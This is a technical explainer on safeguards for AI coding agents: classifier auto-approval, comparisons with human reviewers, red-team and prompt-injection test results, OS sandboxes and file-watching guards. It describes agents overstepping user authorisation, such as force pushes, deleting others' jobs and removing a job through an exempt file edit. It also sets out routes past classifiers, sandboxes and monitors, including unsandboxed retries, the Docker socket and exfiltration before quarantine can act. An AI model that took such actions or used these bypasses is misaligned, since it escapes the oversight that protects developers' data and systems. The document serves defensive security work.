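Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, while people approve 97% in Claude Code. An approval rate doesn't show how careful a reviewer is, because it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the reviewer refuses. On OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running remote code or sending data out. The injection figure was 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI considers most of those extra misses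 too minor to need blocking, and its researchers often agreed. Its testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

To compare its classifier directly with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

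Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. By subtraction, 137 commands were blocked by both and 110 by neither.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

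The bottom row of disagreements shows that if these testers had checked everything auto mode allowed, they would have stopped 6 of those 116 commands, raising the combined rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A routine human prompt after the classifier would have added very little in this setting.

Fatigue explains only some of the testers' failures. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh reviewers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands. One likely reason is that they had nothing of their own at risk. The web shop's developer, with production keys on the laptop, might look harder at a command that deletes a database. A reviewer can also catch more dangerous commands by refusing more commands overall, and Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the testers and the classifier blocked in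 this study.

Yan's participants did much better by comparison. The two reported differences suggest that those who approved each action blocked about 5.6 percentage points more overreach than the automated review did, though that gap could easily be chance. They faced only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas a developer may see hundreds of prompts without needing to refuse one. Human review probably works best when there are few prompts and a fair share of them should be refused.

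### Evidence from real sessions and from attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

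These are shares of flagged sessions, so they overstate how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual review because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every call when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm, and some of the gap will be due to the work rather than the reviewer.

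In a two-week pilot for Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the repository and rules on handling data. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

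Anthropic commissioned another evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex was 5.83% with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

The zero is limited evidence of the classifier's effect, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. In bypass mode, which has no classifier, only 0.09% of attempts against them succeeded on average. OpenAI's reviewer had more attacks to stop, so its effect is easier to measure. It cut successful attacks by about 70%. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before the results appeared.

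Even if no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 720 trials that is 0.4%, but these are ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are hardly independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives a limit of about 4%, which applies only to attacks similar to those in the test.

Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that researchers have since bypassed the classifier with an attack that the commissioned test did not include. The developer and writer Willison (2026) welcomed the Trajectory Labs result but wanted more independent confirmation. Anthropic itself says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

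### False blocks and misses over 1,000 calls

A classifier can block a harmless action, which slows the work, or miss a harmful one. Anthropic published rates for both errors when auto mode was new. The complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration.

The 17% comes from only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push.

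Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 calls and 10 of them overstep. The first stage on its own blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, so the expected numbers are:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 990 | 84 | 4 |
| Harmful calls missed, of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The second stage avoids about 80 mistaken blocks but lets through one more harmful action. With both stages, the developer would get about 12 blocks, 4 of them mistaken. If only 1 call in 1,000 overstepped, about 4 blocks would still be mistaken and less than one would be correct, so most blocks would be mistaken even with this low error rate. Mistaken blocks would rarely bring the prompts back unless several came in a row, because at a rate of 0.4% it takes around 5,000 harmless calls to reach the limit of 20 blocks.

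The rates depend heavily on the work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The tasks involved deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. Each task included both targets the user had authorised and similar ones the agent had to leave alone, such as another person's jobs.

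The agent attempted 142 unsafe changes, and 115 of them (81.0%) went ahead. Of those 115, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. The classifier allowed the other 64, which were 70.3% of the 91 unsafe changes it reviewed. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed (31.9%).

In one request, the classifier could block the agent if it tried to cancel a colleague's job with the usual command. When that command wasn't available, the agent could remove the job from `jobs.json` in the project directory, which was exempt from the check as an ordinary file edit. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to avoid the check. Current versions still exempt most project edits, so auto mode doesn't reliably protect live operational data that a team keeps in its repository.

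Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%. Their test concentrates on cases near the limit of what the user authorised, while Anthropic's examples came from everyday work. They used simulated command-line tools and a single agent model, and a language model graded the actions, agreeing with a human on 44 of 50. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The result is best read as a warning about vague requests. If a user tells an agent to "clean up the old cart branches", the classifier must infer which branches the user meant without receiving the list of branches the agent found.

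### Judging effects instead of text

More context would not fix every miss, because the classifier, like a permission rule, checks the text of a command and not what the command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer that checks only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart.

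With auto mode, harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The experiment used a different classifier model from Anthropic's product and an agent other than Claude, so these are not the product's error rates. But they show that reading commands helps a reviewer little when the harm is in the code that the commands run.

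Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that judges a command after running it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files, and runs the command there with the network disabled. It then gives a language model a short report of which files changed, which credentials the command read and which connections it attempted. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves, and otherwise restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

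When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and 10.0% on SABER. Run separately, Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the report, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of them, even with the full conversation. It could flag unknown tools without being able to tell which were harmful.

The median review took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report. The method only works for effects that Caper can undo, so Caper disables the network while the command runs. An upload to a real server could not be undone by the time the reviewer read about it. Malicious code could also detect the trial run and do nothing harmful until later, and neither set of tasks included such an attack.

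## Confining file access with the operating system

An operating-system sandbox limits which files a command, and any program it starts, can open. These limits also apply to malicious packages and misleading scripts that permission rules and classifiers can miss. The protection depends on the sandbox's settings. By default, some sandboxes let commands read almost the whole disk, and some of the agent's tools may run outside the sandbox.

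### Confinement before a command starts

To open a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The call specifies the file's path and whether to open it for reading or writing. The kernel normally checks that the user's account has permission. A sandbox adds another check that applies only to certain processes.

This check has to be in place before the command begins, because an unconfined program could open a file or start a helper before the limits took effect. When the agent requests `npm test`, a typical Linux launcher works in this order:

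1. It creates a child process, which at first runs only the launcher's own trusted code.
2. The child process gives up the access that the command shouldn't have.
3. The child replaces its code with `npm`. The restrictions remain because they belong to the process, whatever program it runs.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source Linux sandbox that adds a pause before the last step. The child process waits until a supervising process is ready, so none of the command's code runs unsupervised.

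`npm` starts Node, which may start a compiler or a shell. Each new process inherits its parent's restrictions. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* (2021) describes one mechanism that works this way, with rules that apply to the thread that sets them and all its future children. A process can add further restrictions but can't remove those it inherited.

A sandboxed process could try to escape through programs such as `sudo`, which run with more rights than the user who starts them. Bubblewrap, a sandboxing tool for Linux, prevents this by setting a flag that stops any process in the sandbox from gaining privileges this way.

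### What Linux, macOS and Windows provide

Linux assembles its directory tree from mounts, each of which attaches a disk or an existing directory at some path. A mount namespace gives a group of processes a private version of that tree. According to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page, bubblewrap creates a new, empty namespace and fills it with whatever its command-line options specify. A command run in that namespace can't reach any directory that the options leave out.

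Codex uses bubblewrap to mount the whole disk as read-only and then mount the project again as writable, as Barbaste and colleagues found in its source code. These mounts don't affect other programs on the machine. Bubblewrap runs without administrator rights, but it needs a kernel feature called user namespaces. Ubuntu has restricted that feature by default since version 24.04, so an administrator may have to add an exception first.

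Landlock, part of the Linux kernel, attaches access rules to parts of the directory tree without changing the tree itself. A rule might permit reading and writing anywhere below the shop's project directory. Once a process has restricted a type of access, the kernel refuses that access wherever no rule permits it. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that any process can restrict itself this way without special rights, and that the rules add to the system's existing controls. A rule therefore can't give the agent access to a file that the developer's account may not open. Codex now uses Landlock only as a fallback for bubblewrap.

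Seccomp, another Linux mechanism, filters system calls by type. It can forbid a whole kind of operation, but it can't limit writes to one directory, because programs pass file paths as pointers to memory and the filter can't follow them. Sandboxes therefore use seccomp alongside the other two. Claude Code, for example, has an optional seccomp filter that stops commands from opening Unix domain sockets, the local channels through which programs on one machine communicate.

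On macOS, agents use the built-in Seatbelt framework. The launcher supplies a profile of allow and deny rules, and the kernel checks each operation against it. Seatbelt checks the path after following any links. Because `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, Anthropic tells developers to use the longer path when they grant access.

Windows gives every process a token that records whose rights the process has. Each account or group has a security identifier (SID), and each file has a list of the SIDs that may use it. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex added an artificial SID called `sandbox-write`, gave it write access only to chosen directories, and ran commands with a write-restricted token. OpenAI says a write succeeds only if both the developer's own identity and a SID on the token's restricted list have permission. The commands therefore can't write to the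 developer's SSH directory, because the developer has permission there but no SID on the restricted list does.

That version needs no administrator rights, and Codex still has it as a fallback. OpenAI now recommends a mode that runs commands under separate accounts with fewer privileges and adds firewall rules. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. A developer on Windows can get the Linux sandbox by running Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment.

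### One permitted write and one refused write

Suppose the agent runs the cart tests on Linux, inside a bubblewrap sandbox laid out like Codex's. The test runner updates `src/cart/total.snap`, a file of expected results. Meanwhile, code in a malicious package tries to add a line to `~/.zshrc`, the developer's shell settings file. The kernel handles both requests in the same way:

1. Each process makes a system call to open its file for writing.
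2. The kernel follows each path through the sandbox's private directory tree. The results file is on the writable mount of the project. The shell settings are on the read-only mount that covers the rest of the disk.
3. The kernel checks the ordinary file permissions. The developer owns both files, so both requests pass.
4. The kernel checks whether the mount permits writing. It opens the results file, and the test runner saves its changes. For `~/.zshrc`, it returns the error "Read-only file system", and the package never gets an open file to write to.

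Without a sandbox, both writes would have succeeded at the third step. Landlock and Seatbelt would also refuse the second write, but they would do so because no rule permits it. The error message would also be different.

### Why commands can still read the SSH keys

According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer has added, but it can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories.

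The likely reason is convenience. A test run reads its interpreter, system libraries, certificates and settings from many parts of the disk, and a list of them all would be long and easy to get wrong. It usually writes to only a few places. An unwanted write also does harm immediately, whereas an unwanted read does harm only once the data leaves the machine. NVIDIA's security team likewise calls blocking writes outside the workspace mandatory but only recommends blocking reads outside it.

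By default, any command the agent runs can read the web shop's SSH keys, the cloud credentials in `~/.aws/credentials` and the project's `.env` file, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Network limits make theft harder, but a password that appears in test output, as in the earlier example, still goes to the model's provider as part of the conversation.

### A stricter configuration for the web shop

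The following settings close most of these gaps. They belong in the project's `.claude/settings.json` because Claude Code interprets the path `.` as the project directory only in that file and in the project's local settings.

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env"],
      "allowRead": [".", "~/.nvm"],
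      "allowWrite": ["/tmp/cart-build"]
    }
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(.env)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.aws/**)"]
  }
}
```

Each line has a separate purpose:

- `enabled` turns the sandbox on. It is off by default.
- `failIfUnavailable` stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't run.
- `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, when false, prevents the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox.
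- `denyRead` closes the developer's home directory and the shop's `.env` file.
- `allowRead` reopens two places inside the home directory: the project, and the folder where the version manager nvm keeps Node. A developer who installed Node elsewhere can leave out the second path.
- `allowWrite` adds one directory outside the project, for a build that stores its output there. Without such a build, the line is unnecessary.
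- `deny` applies similar limits to Claude Code's own file-reading tool, which runs outside the sandbox.

When read rules overlap, the rule with the more specific path applies. The agent can therefore read the project inside the blocked home directory, but not the project's `.env` file. Tests that load `.env` will now fail, so they need a separate settings file with values that would do no harm if leaked. Other tools that keep settings in the home directory, such as Git, may need their own entries under `allowRead`.

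A developer who works on many repositories should also put `"allowUnsandboxedCommands": false` in their personal settings, where a repository can't override it in current versions. They can also turn on `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` there, which blocks reads from home directories and mounted volumes without a list of paths.

To check the result, the developer can ask Claude to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create an empty file in the home directory and should fail. Typing the command at Claude Code's `!` prompt isn't a valid test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

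### Files that need protection inside the project

Some files in a writable project control the agent. A project's `.claude/settings.json` can define a hook, and `.mcp.json` can name a local tool server. Claude Code runs both outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. If a sandboxed command could edit either file, it could have its own code run later outside the sandbox.

Agents therefore treat such files as protected paths, which stay read-only inside an otherwise writable directory. Claude Code's list includes its settings, skills, custom commands and hooks, as well as shell startup files, editor settings and the parts of `.git` that can make Git run a program. It also blocks names that would make Git treat the project folder as a repository's internal data and read its configuration from there. A developer can't remove this protection with an `allowWrite` entry, only by turning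 off filesystem isolation completely.

Codex protects `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`. Barbaste and colleagues describe all of `.git` as read-only in Codex, which means an ordinary commit can't finish inside the sandbox. Within `.git`, Claude Code blocks only the `hooks` and `config` entries, so the agent can still commit.

NVIDIA wants a stricter rule that lets only a person change an agent's configuration, by editing the file directly. The agent couldn't change it even with a user's approval. NVIDIA also counts instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` as configuration, because injected text saved there would influence every later session. Anthropic's list of protected project files doesn't include `CLAUDE.md`.

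Protecting files sometimes interferes with normal work. If a branch contains a different version of a protected file, `git checkout` fails because it can't replace the file. The developer then has to run the command personally or approve a retry outside the sandbox.

Git worktrees require an exception to the usual limits on write access. A worktree is an additional working directory for a repository, which lets an agent work on one branch while the developer continues on another. The directories share the main repository's `.git` folder, which lies outside the agent's worktree. The agent needs write access to that folder to commit, so Anthropic allows it but still blocks `hooks` and `config`. This means a command in the agent's worktree could also damage branches that the developer or other agents are working on, even though each worktree keeps its edits separate.

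Even a complete list of protected paths leaves the project's own code writable, because the agent has to edit it to fix the cart. A sandboxed command can edit a build script that the developer later runs in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox. The developer needs to review changes to such scripts before running them.

### Fewer prompts, and damage inside the workspace

An agent can run many commands inside a sandbox without asking for permission. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands start without a prompt. Claude Code still prompts the user for some commands, such as those that delete a critical directory or match a specific ask rule.

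Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The post gives no sample size, period or method, so the figure may not hold for other teams. It is broadly in line with OpenAI's record, described earlier, in which about 93% of actions stayed within the Codex sandbox. Both numbers measure interruptions, not how many harmful actions a sandbox prevented.

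A sandbox also does little to protect files that the agent is allowed to change. In the earlier tidying test, the default sandbox would have let the agent delete `.env.old` because the file was in its working directory. Auto-allow may even remove a safeguard, because it lets sandboxed shell commands change project files without a prompt in Manual mode, whereas the file-editing tool requires approval. The developer could add `.env.old` to `denyWrite`, but only after recognising that the file needs protection.

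### Sandlock's reversible workspace

Sandlock can instead hold back a command's changes until someone has looked at them. By default, it intercepts the system calls that change files and sends the changes to a separate layer, a method called copy-on-write. The command finds its own changes in place when it reads the files back, while the originals stay as they were. When the command ends, Sandlock can do one of three things:

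- commit the changes, which merges them into the real directory
- abort, which discards them
- keep them in the separate layer for inspection.

A dry run shows what a command would change without applying it. For the tidying task, it would have listed the deletion of `.env.old` while the file still existed. The idea is similar to Caper's, described in the previous section, and neither system can undo network traffic, which is the main limit of both.

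Sandlock uses Landlock for rules that can be decided before a command starts, such as whether it may write to `src/cart`, and the kernel enforces these rules directly. Other decisions depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which address it tries to reach or which program it starts next. For these, seccomp can pause a system call and notify a supervising process, which allows the call, refuses it or carries it out on the program's behalf. If neither method can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

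This allows limits to change during a task. `npm install` needs the network and must write to `node_modules`, but the tests that follow may need neither. A program that embeds Sandlock can supply a function that detects when the test runner starts and withdraws network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn against blocking programs by name in this function, because malicious code can rename a tool or include its own version. They instead use the name as a signal to tighten the kernel's limits.

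A supervisor of this kind has to avoid a race in which it reads a harmless address from the program's memory and approves it, but another thread replaces the address before the kernel acts. Sandlock copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. When a program starts another one, Sandlock freezes every process that could alter the arguments while it checks them. It refuses the call if it can't freeze them all.

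Wang and Zheng found that running the trivial `echo` command on a six-core workstation took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, of which 5 were overhead, and 44 times as long in a new Docker container. A hundred such commands would take about 0.6 seconds in Sandlock and 26 seconds in new containers. An agent that keeps one container open for the whole session would avoid most of that difference.

The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within normal variation between runs. Network calls that go through the supervisor are slower. A short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but the added delay is negligible compared with the time a request to a language model takes.

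The evidence on security is much weaker. Ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted paths or exceeding a memory limit, all had the expected result. They confirm that Sandlock applies its rules, but none involved an attacker trying to break out. Python, Node, `make` and `pytest` ran without modification once they had access to their temporary directories, and the paper leaves a wider compatibility study for later. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or newer and will not start on older versions.

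### Containers and microVMs

A process sandbox like those above runs commands on the developer's system with the developer's tools. A container gives the commands a separate set of files, called an image, but still uses the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel. The startup times below are approximate and come from Wang and Zheng.

| | Process sandbox | Container | MicroVM |
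|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | shared with the host | shared with the host | its own |
| Files | the host's, with limits | an image, plus any host directories the user mounts | a separate disk, plus any project files the user shares |
| Developer's tools | already available | need installing in the image | need installing in the virtual machine |
| Startup time | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | 300 ms (Docker) | 100 ms (Firecracker) |

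Process sandboxes and containers share the host's kernel, so malicious code inside one could exploit a kernel flaw to take control of the host. Code in a microVM would first have to break out of the virtual machine. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for this reason, and Wang and Zheng consider a microVM the right choice when hostile users share a machine. Google's gVisor is a compromise that puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host, but it slows some build tools and doesn't support everything they do.

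Stronger separation makes it harder to use the developer's existing setup. InfoQ reports that OpenAI considered using Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, for Codex. OpenAI rejected it because Codex works directly with the developer's tools and repositories, and because some editions of Windows don't include Windows Sandbox.

Neither a container nor a microVM protects the files that the developer shares with it. If the developer mounts their whole home directory in a container, the agent can read the SSH keys there. If the project directory is writable, the agent can still delete `.env.old`.

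Barbaste and colleagues found that the eleven agents in their study vary widely:

| Isolation in July 2026 | Agents |
|---|---|
| Process sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Optional process sandbox for Linux and macOS | Claude Code |
| Containers or remote machines | OpenHands |
| A choice of environments, including containers | Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| None built in | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi |

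Some of these agents can do more than the table shows. Gemini CLI can also use containers, and Pi supports sandboxes through extensions. A product's size is a poor guide to its isolation. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has about 642,000 lines of code but no operating-system sandbox of its own. If a user chooses to run commands locally, only rules and approvals limit those commands.

### Ways around the boundary

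A sandbox restricts only the processes inside it, which in Claude Code are shell commands and any processes they start. The built-in file and web tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside it. A `denyRead` entry for the SSH directory stops `cat` from reading a key, but it doesn't stop the `Read` tool, which follows permission rules instead, so the configuration above lists some paths twice.

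Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime. The runtime uses the same mechanisms as the built-in sandbox, bubblewrap and Seatbelt. On macOS, it checks protected paths at every write. On Linux, it builds the list of protected paths once at launch, so it won't protect the configuration of a repository that the agent clones later. The developer should inspect anything the session created before using it outside the sandbox.

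Some commands, commonly Docker, don't work in the sandbox, and the developer can exempt them through `excludedCommands`. An exempt command runs with the developer's full access, and it may take its instructions from a file that the agent can edit. For example, `docker compose` reads a project file that sets which containers to start and which host directories they can access. A developer who needs the exemption should keep the pattern as narrow as possible, add an ask rule, and read the file before approving the command. Often the tool only needs write access to one more directory, and then `allowWrite` is safer because the command stays in the sandbox.

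When a sandboxed command fails, Claude Code lets the agent ask to rerun it without the sandbox. In Manual mode, the retry normally triggers a prompt, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. The web shop's rule for `npm test` would therefore let the test suite, and any package code it loads, run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents unsandboxed retries. A developer who wants to keep the option can instead add an ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which takes precedence over the allow rule.

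A sandboxed process can also get around its restrictions by sending requests to a program outside the sandbox that has more access. Docker's background service accepts requests through a local socket and can start a container with access to any file on the host. Anthropic warns that allowing the agent to use this socket effectively gives it access to the host system. On Linux, Claude Code blocks such sockets only if the optional seccomp filter is present, so developers should install it. On macOS, the equivalent risk is Apple Events, which let one application control another. The sandbox blocks them by default, and changing the setting to allow them would let a command launch other applications outside the sandbox.

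Finally, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap is missing on Linux or the platform doesn't support sandboxing. The developer might then approve fewer prompts and take more risks, believing that a boundary exists. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code fail closed, and an organisation can enforce it through managed settings, together with the ban on retries. In current versions, that ban also makes Claude Code ignore exemptions from a repository. Developers can still add exemptions in their personal settings, so an organisation that can't accept that has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine that the organisation controls.

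## Guard processes that watch the filesystem

A sandbox allows any edit inside the writable project, including one that deletes half the code in the cart module. A guard process can catch some of this damage. It is a separate program that checks file changes and blocks, reverses or reports the harmful ones. Most guards detect a change only after it has happened, so they can undo damage to the project but can't recall data that has already left the machine.

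### How a guard learns of a change

Scanning every file in a project again and again would be slow, so a guard asks the operating system to report activity. Linux and macOS each have two main interfaces for this:

| Interface | Reports reads? | Identifies the process? | Can refuse an access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| inotify (Linux) | yes | no | no |
| fanotify (Linux) | yes | yes | yes, for opening, reading and executing |
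| FSEvents (macOS) | no | no | no |
| Endpoint Security (macOS) | reports when a file is opened | yes | yes, for several operations, including opening and renaming |

With inotify, the guard gives the kernel a list of files and directories to watch and receives an event when a program opens, reads, changes or deletes one of them. According to the Linux manual page *inotify(7)*, an event contains no information about the user or process that caused it, so the guard can't easily distinguish its own file activity from that of other processes.

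The Linux manual page *fanotify(7)* describes two types of event, which both include the process ID. Notification events report something that has already happened. Permission events suspend the program until the guard allows or denies its request. They cover opening, reading and executing a file, but the manual lists none for deleting or renaming one. A guard could therefore stop a script from opening `.env`, but could only report the deletion of `.env.old`.

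Apple designed FSEvents for backup software and similar programs that monitor a large tree of files. A background service collects changes from the kernel, combines those that occur close together and keeps a lasting record of them. A guard can use this record to find out where files changed while it wasn't running. Apple warns in its *Technology Overview* that FSEvents is not intended for virus checkers or other programs that need to pre-empt a change. The event types in *bsd/sys/fsevents.h*, part of the macOS kernel source, include creation, deletion, renaming and modification, but not opening or reading.

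macOS security products use an interface called Endpoint Security. A program that connects to it, called a client, can ask for notifications or for authorisation requests, which it must answer before the operation goes ahead. The security software company Elastic lists opening, renaming, linking and memory-mapping a file among the operations a client can refuse. Events also contain details of the process. For a program launch, these include its path, parent process, signing status and user, according to WithSecure's *ESFang*.

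### From event to quarantine in deadpush

deadpush is an open-source guard written for AI coding agents. Its maintainers have archived it and no longer update it, but its documentation describes a complete watcher. One command starts a background process that monitors the repository, and also installs Git hooks.

Suppose the agent working on the cart writes a debugging script, `debug-cart.js`, and copies the shop's payment key into it. A guard of this kind would work through these steps:

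1. **Event.** The operating system reports a new or changed file, and the guard looks up its path.
2. **Path check.** Some files deserve attention because of their name or location. deadpush protects deployment, Docker and build-server settings, and flags scratch files and instruction files for language models.
3. **Content check.** The guard reads the file and searches for known patterns. Here it should find the payment key. deadpush looks for API keys, tokens and passwords, and treats matches in test files as less serious, since those often contain invented keys. It also searches for risky code, such as calls to `eval`, and for text that resembles prompt injection.
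4. **Comparison.** For an existing file, the guard compares the new version with an earlier one. deadpush flags a rewrite that leaves a file nearly empty or removes more than 50% of its lines. If the cart module had 400 lines, a version with 180 would trigger the check.
5. **Verdict.** The guard accepts the file or blocks it. Each block lowers a "Safety Score", which falls further when several agents produce a burst of dangerous changes.
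6. **Quarantine or restore.** The guard moves a blocked file out of the project without deleting it, so the developer can inspect it and put it back. deadpush can also run the project's tests after a change and, if they fail, restore the earlier version from Git.
7. **Log.** The guard records what it did. Agents can query deadpush for its status and a list of quarantined files, which may help them understand why a file has disappeared.

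deadpush also has an MCP server through which an agent can submit a file for checking before it is written. The agent can bypass it, as with any MCP guard, but the background process should then find the file after the write. The server, the background process and the Git hooks all run the same checks, and the documentation claims that this leaves no bypass between them. It does make their verdicts consistent. It doesn't help if the background process never receives an event, in which case the file goes unchecked until someone commits or pushes it.

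The only information on how well *deadpush* (harrisahmad55, 2026) works comes from its own documentation, which gives no detection or false-alarm rates. No independent evaluation appears to exist. The developer listed the tool on the product site PeerPush in August, and the listing has no user reviews. The project is more useful as an example of the design than as something to install.

Any guard that restores files from Git can recover only committed versions. If the developer had worked on the cart module for an hour without committing, the restored version would not include that work, though the quarantined copy might. Git can't restore `.env.old`, because projects normally keep such files out of the repository, and once the agent deletes the file, the guard has nothing to quarantine.

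A guard can undo a deletion only if it or the filesystem has kept a copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents misuse files, argues that the filesystem itself should make an agent's changes visible and reversible. Sandlock's copy-on-write layer, described in the previous section, is one way to do this.

### Why quarantine can't recall a leaked key

Suppose that the agent, while debugging, writes a script that copies the settings in `.env` to a new file and uploads that file to a text-sharing site. The guard watches for changes but not for reads. The delays below are invented, but a real sequence could look much like this:

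| Time | The script | The guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | reads the payment key from `.env` | receives no event |
| 10 ms | finishes writing `debug-env.txt` | |
| 15 ms | starts the upload | receives an event for the new file |
| 40 ms | finishes the upload | is still checking the contents |
| 60 ms | | finds the key |
| 70 ms | | moves the file to quarantine |

After 70 milliseconds, the project is clean, so the agent can't commit the file by accident and colleagues won't receive it. But the key reached the outside server 30 milliseconds earlier, so the developer has to cancel it and issue a new one. The guard helped mainly by raising the alarm.

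A faster guard wouldn't solve this. If it moved the file after 20 milliseconds, the script would still hold the key in memory and could finish the upload. The script could also have sent the key straight from memory without creating a file, and a guard that watches only for file changes would not have detected it. The delay can also be much longer. The sample code in Apple's *Using the File System Events API* sets a latency of three seconds, which is plenty of time for an upload or a Git commit.

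### Asking before the file opens

With a permission event, the script has to wait at 0 milliseconds while the guard decides whether to let it open `.env`. If the guard denies access, the script receives an error and never obtains the key. A sandbox rule that blocks `.env` would have the same effect, but the guard is a program, so it can also base its decision on which process made the request, or ask the developer.

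File access now depends on the guard, so a slow response delays the program that requested the file, and on macOS it can delay parts of the system. Apple therefore sets deadlines for authorisation requests. In *Endpoint Security Framework deadline*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, one developer measured a deadline of 15 seconds for opening a file, which leaves little time for a person to read a prompt. Another developer there reported that macOS had terminated a client for responding too late.

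macOS 27 adds a type of client that suits coding agents better. According to Apple's *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)*, it can authorise the actions of the processes that the guard starts, and of every process that those start in turn, but it can't observe anyone else's. It still needs an entitlement, a special permission built into the signed program. Unlike an ordinary client, it doesn't need administrator rights or the user's consent to read the whole disk.

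An Apple security engineer says in *New EndpointSecurity helper functions* that agents are the main intended use. This client can extend its deadlines because it only holds up processes that the user could already stop, none of which are critical system services. A harness could therefore pause the agent's command when it tries to open `.env` and wait for the developer to decide. The developer would be judging an actual file access rather than the text of a command, though approval fatigue would still be a problem.

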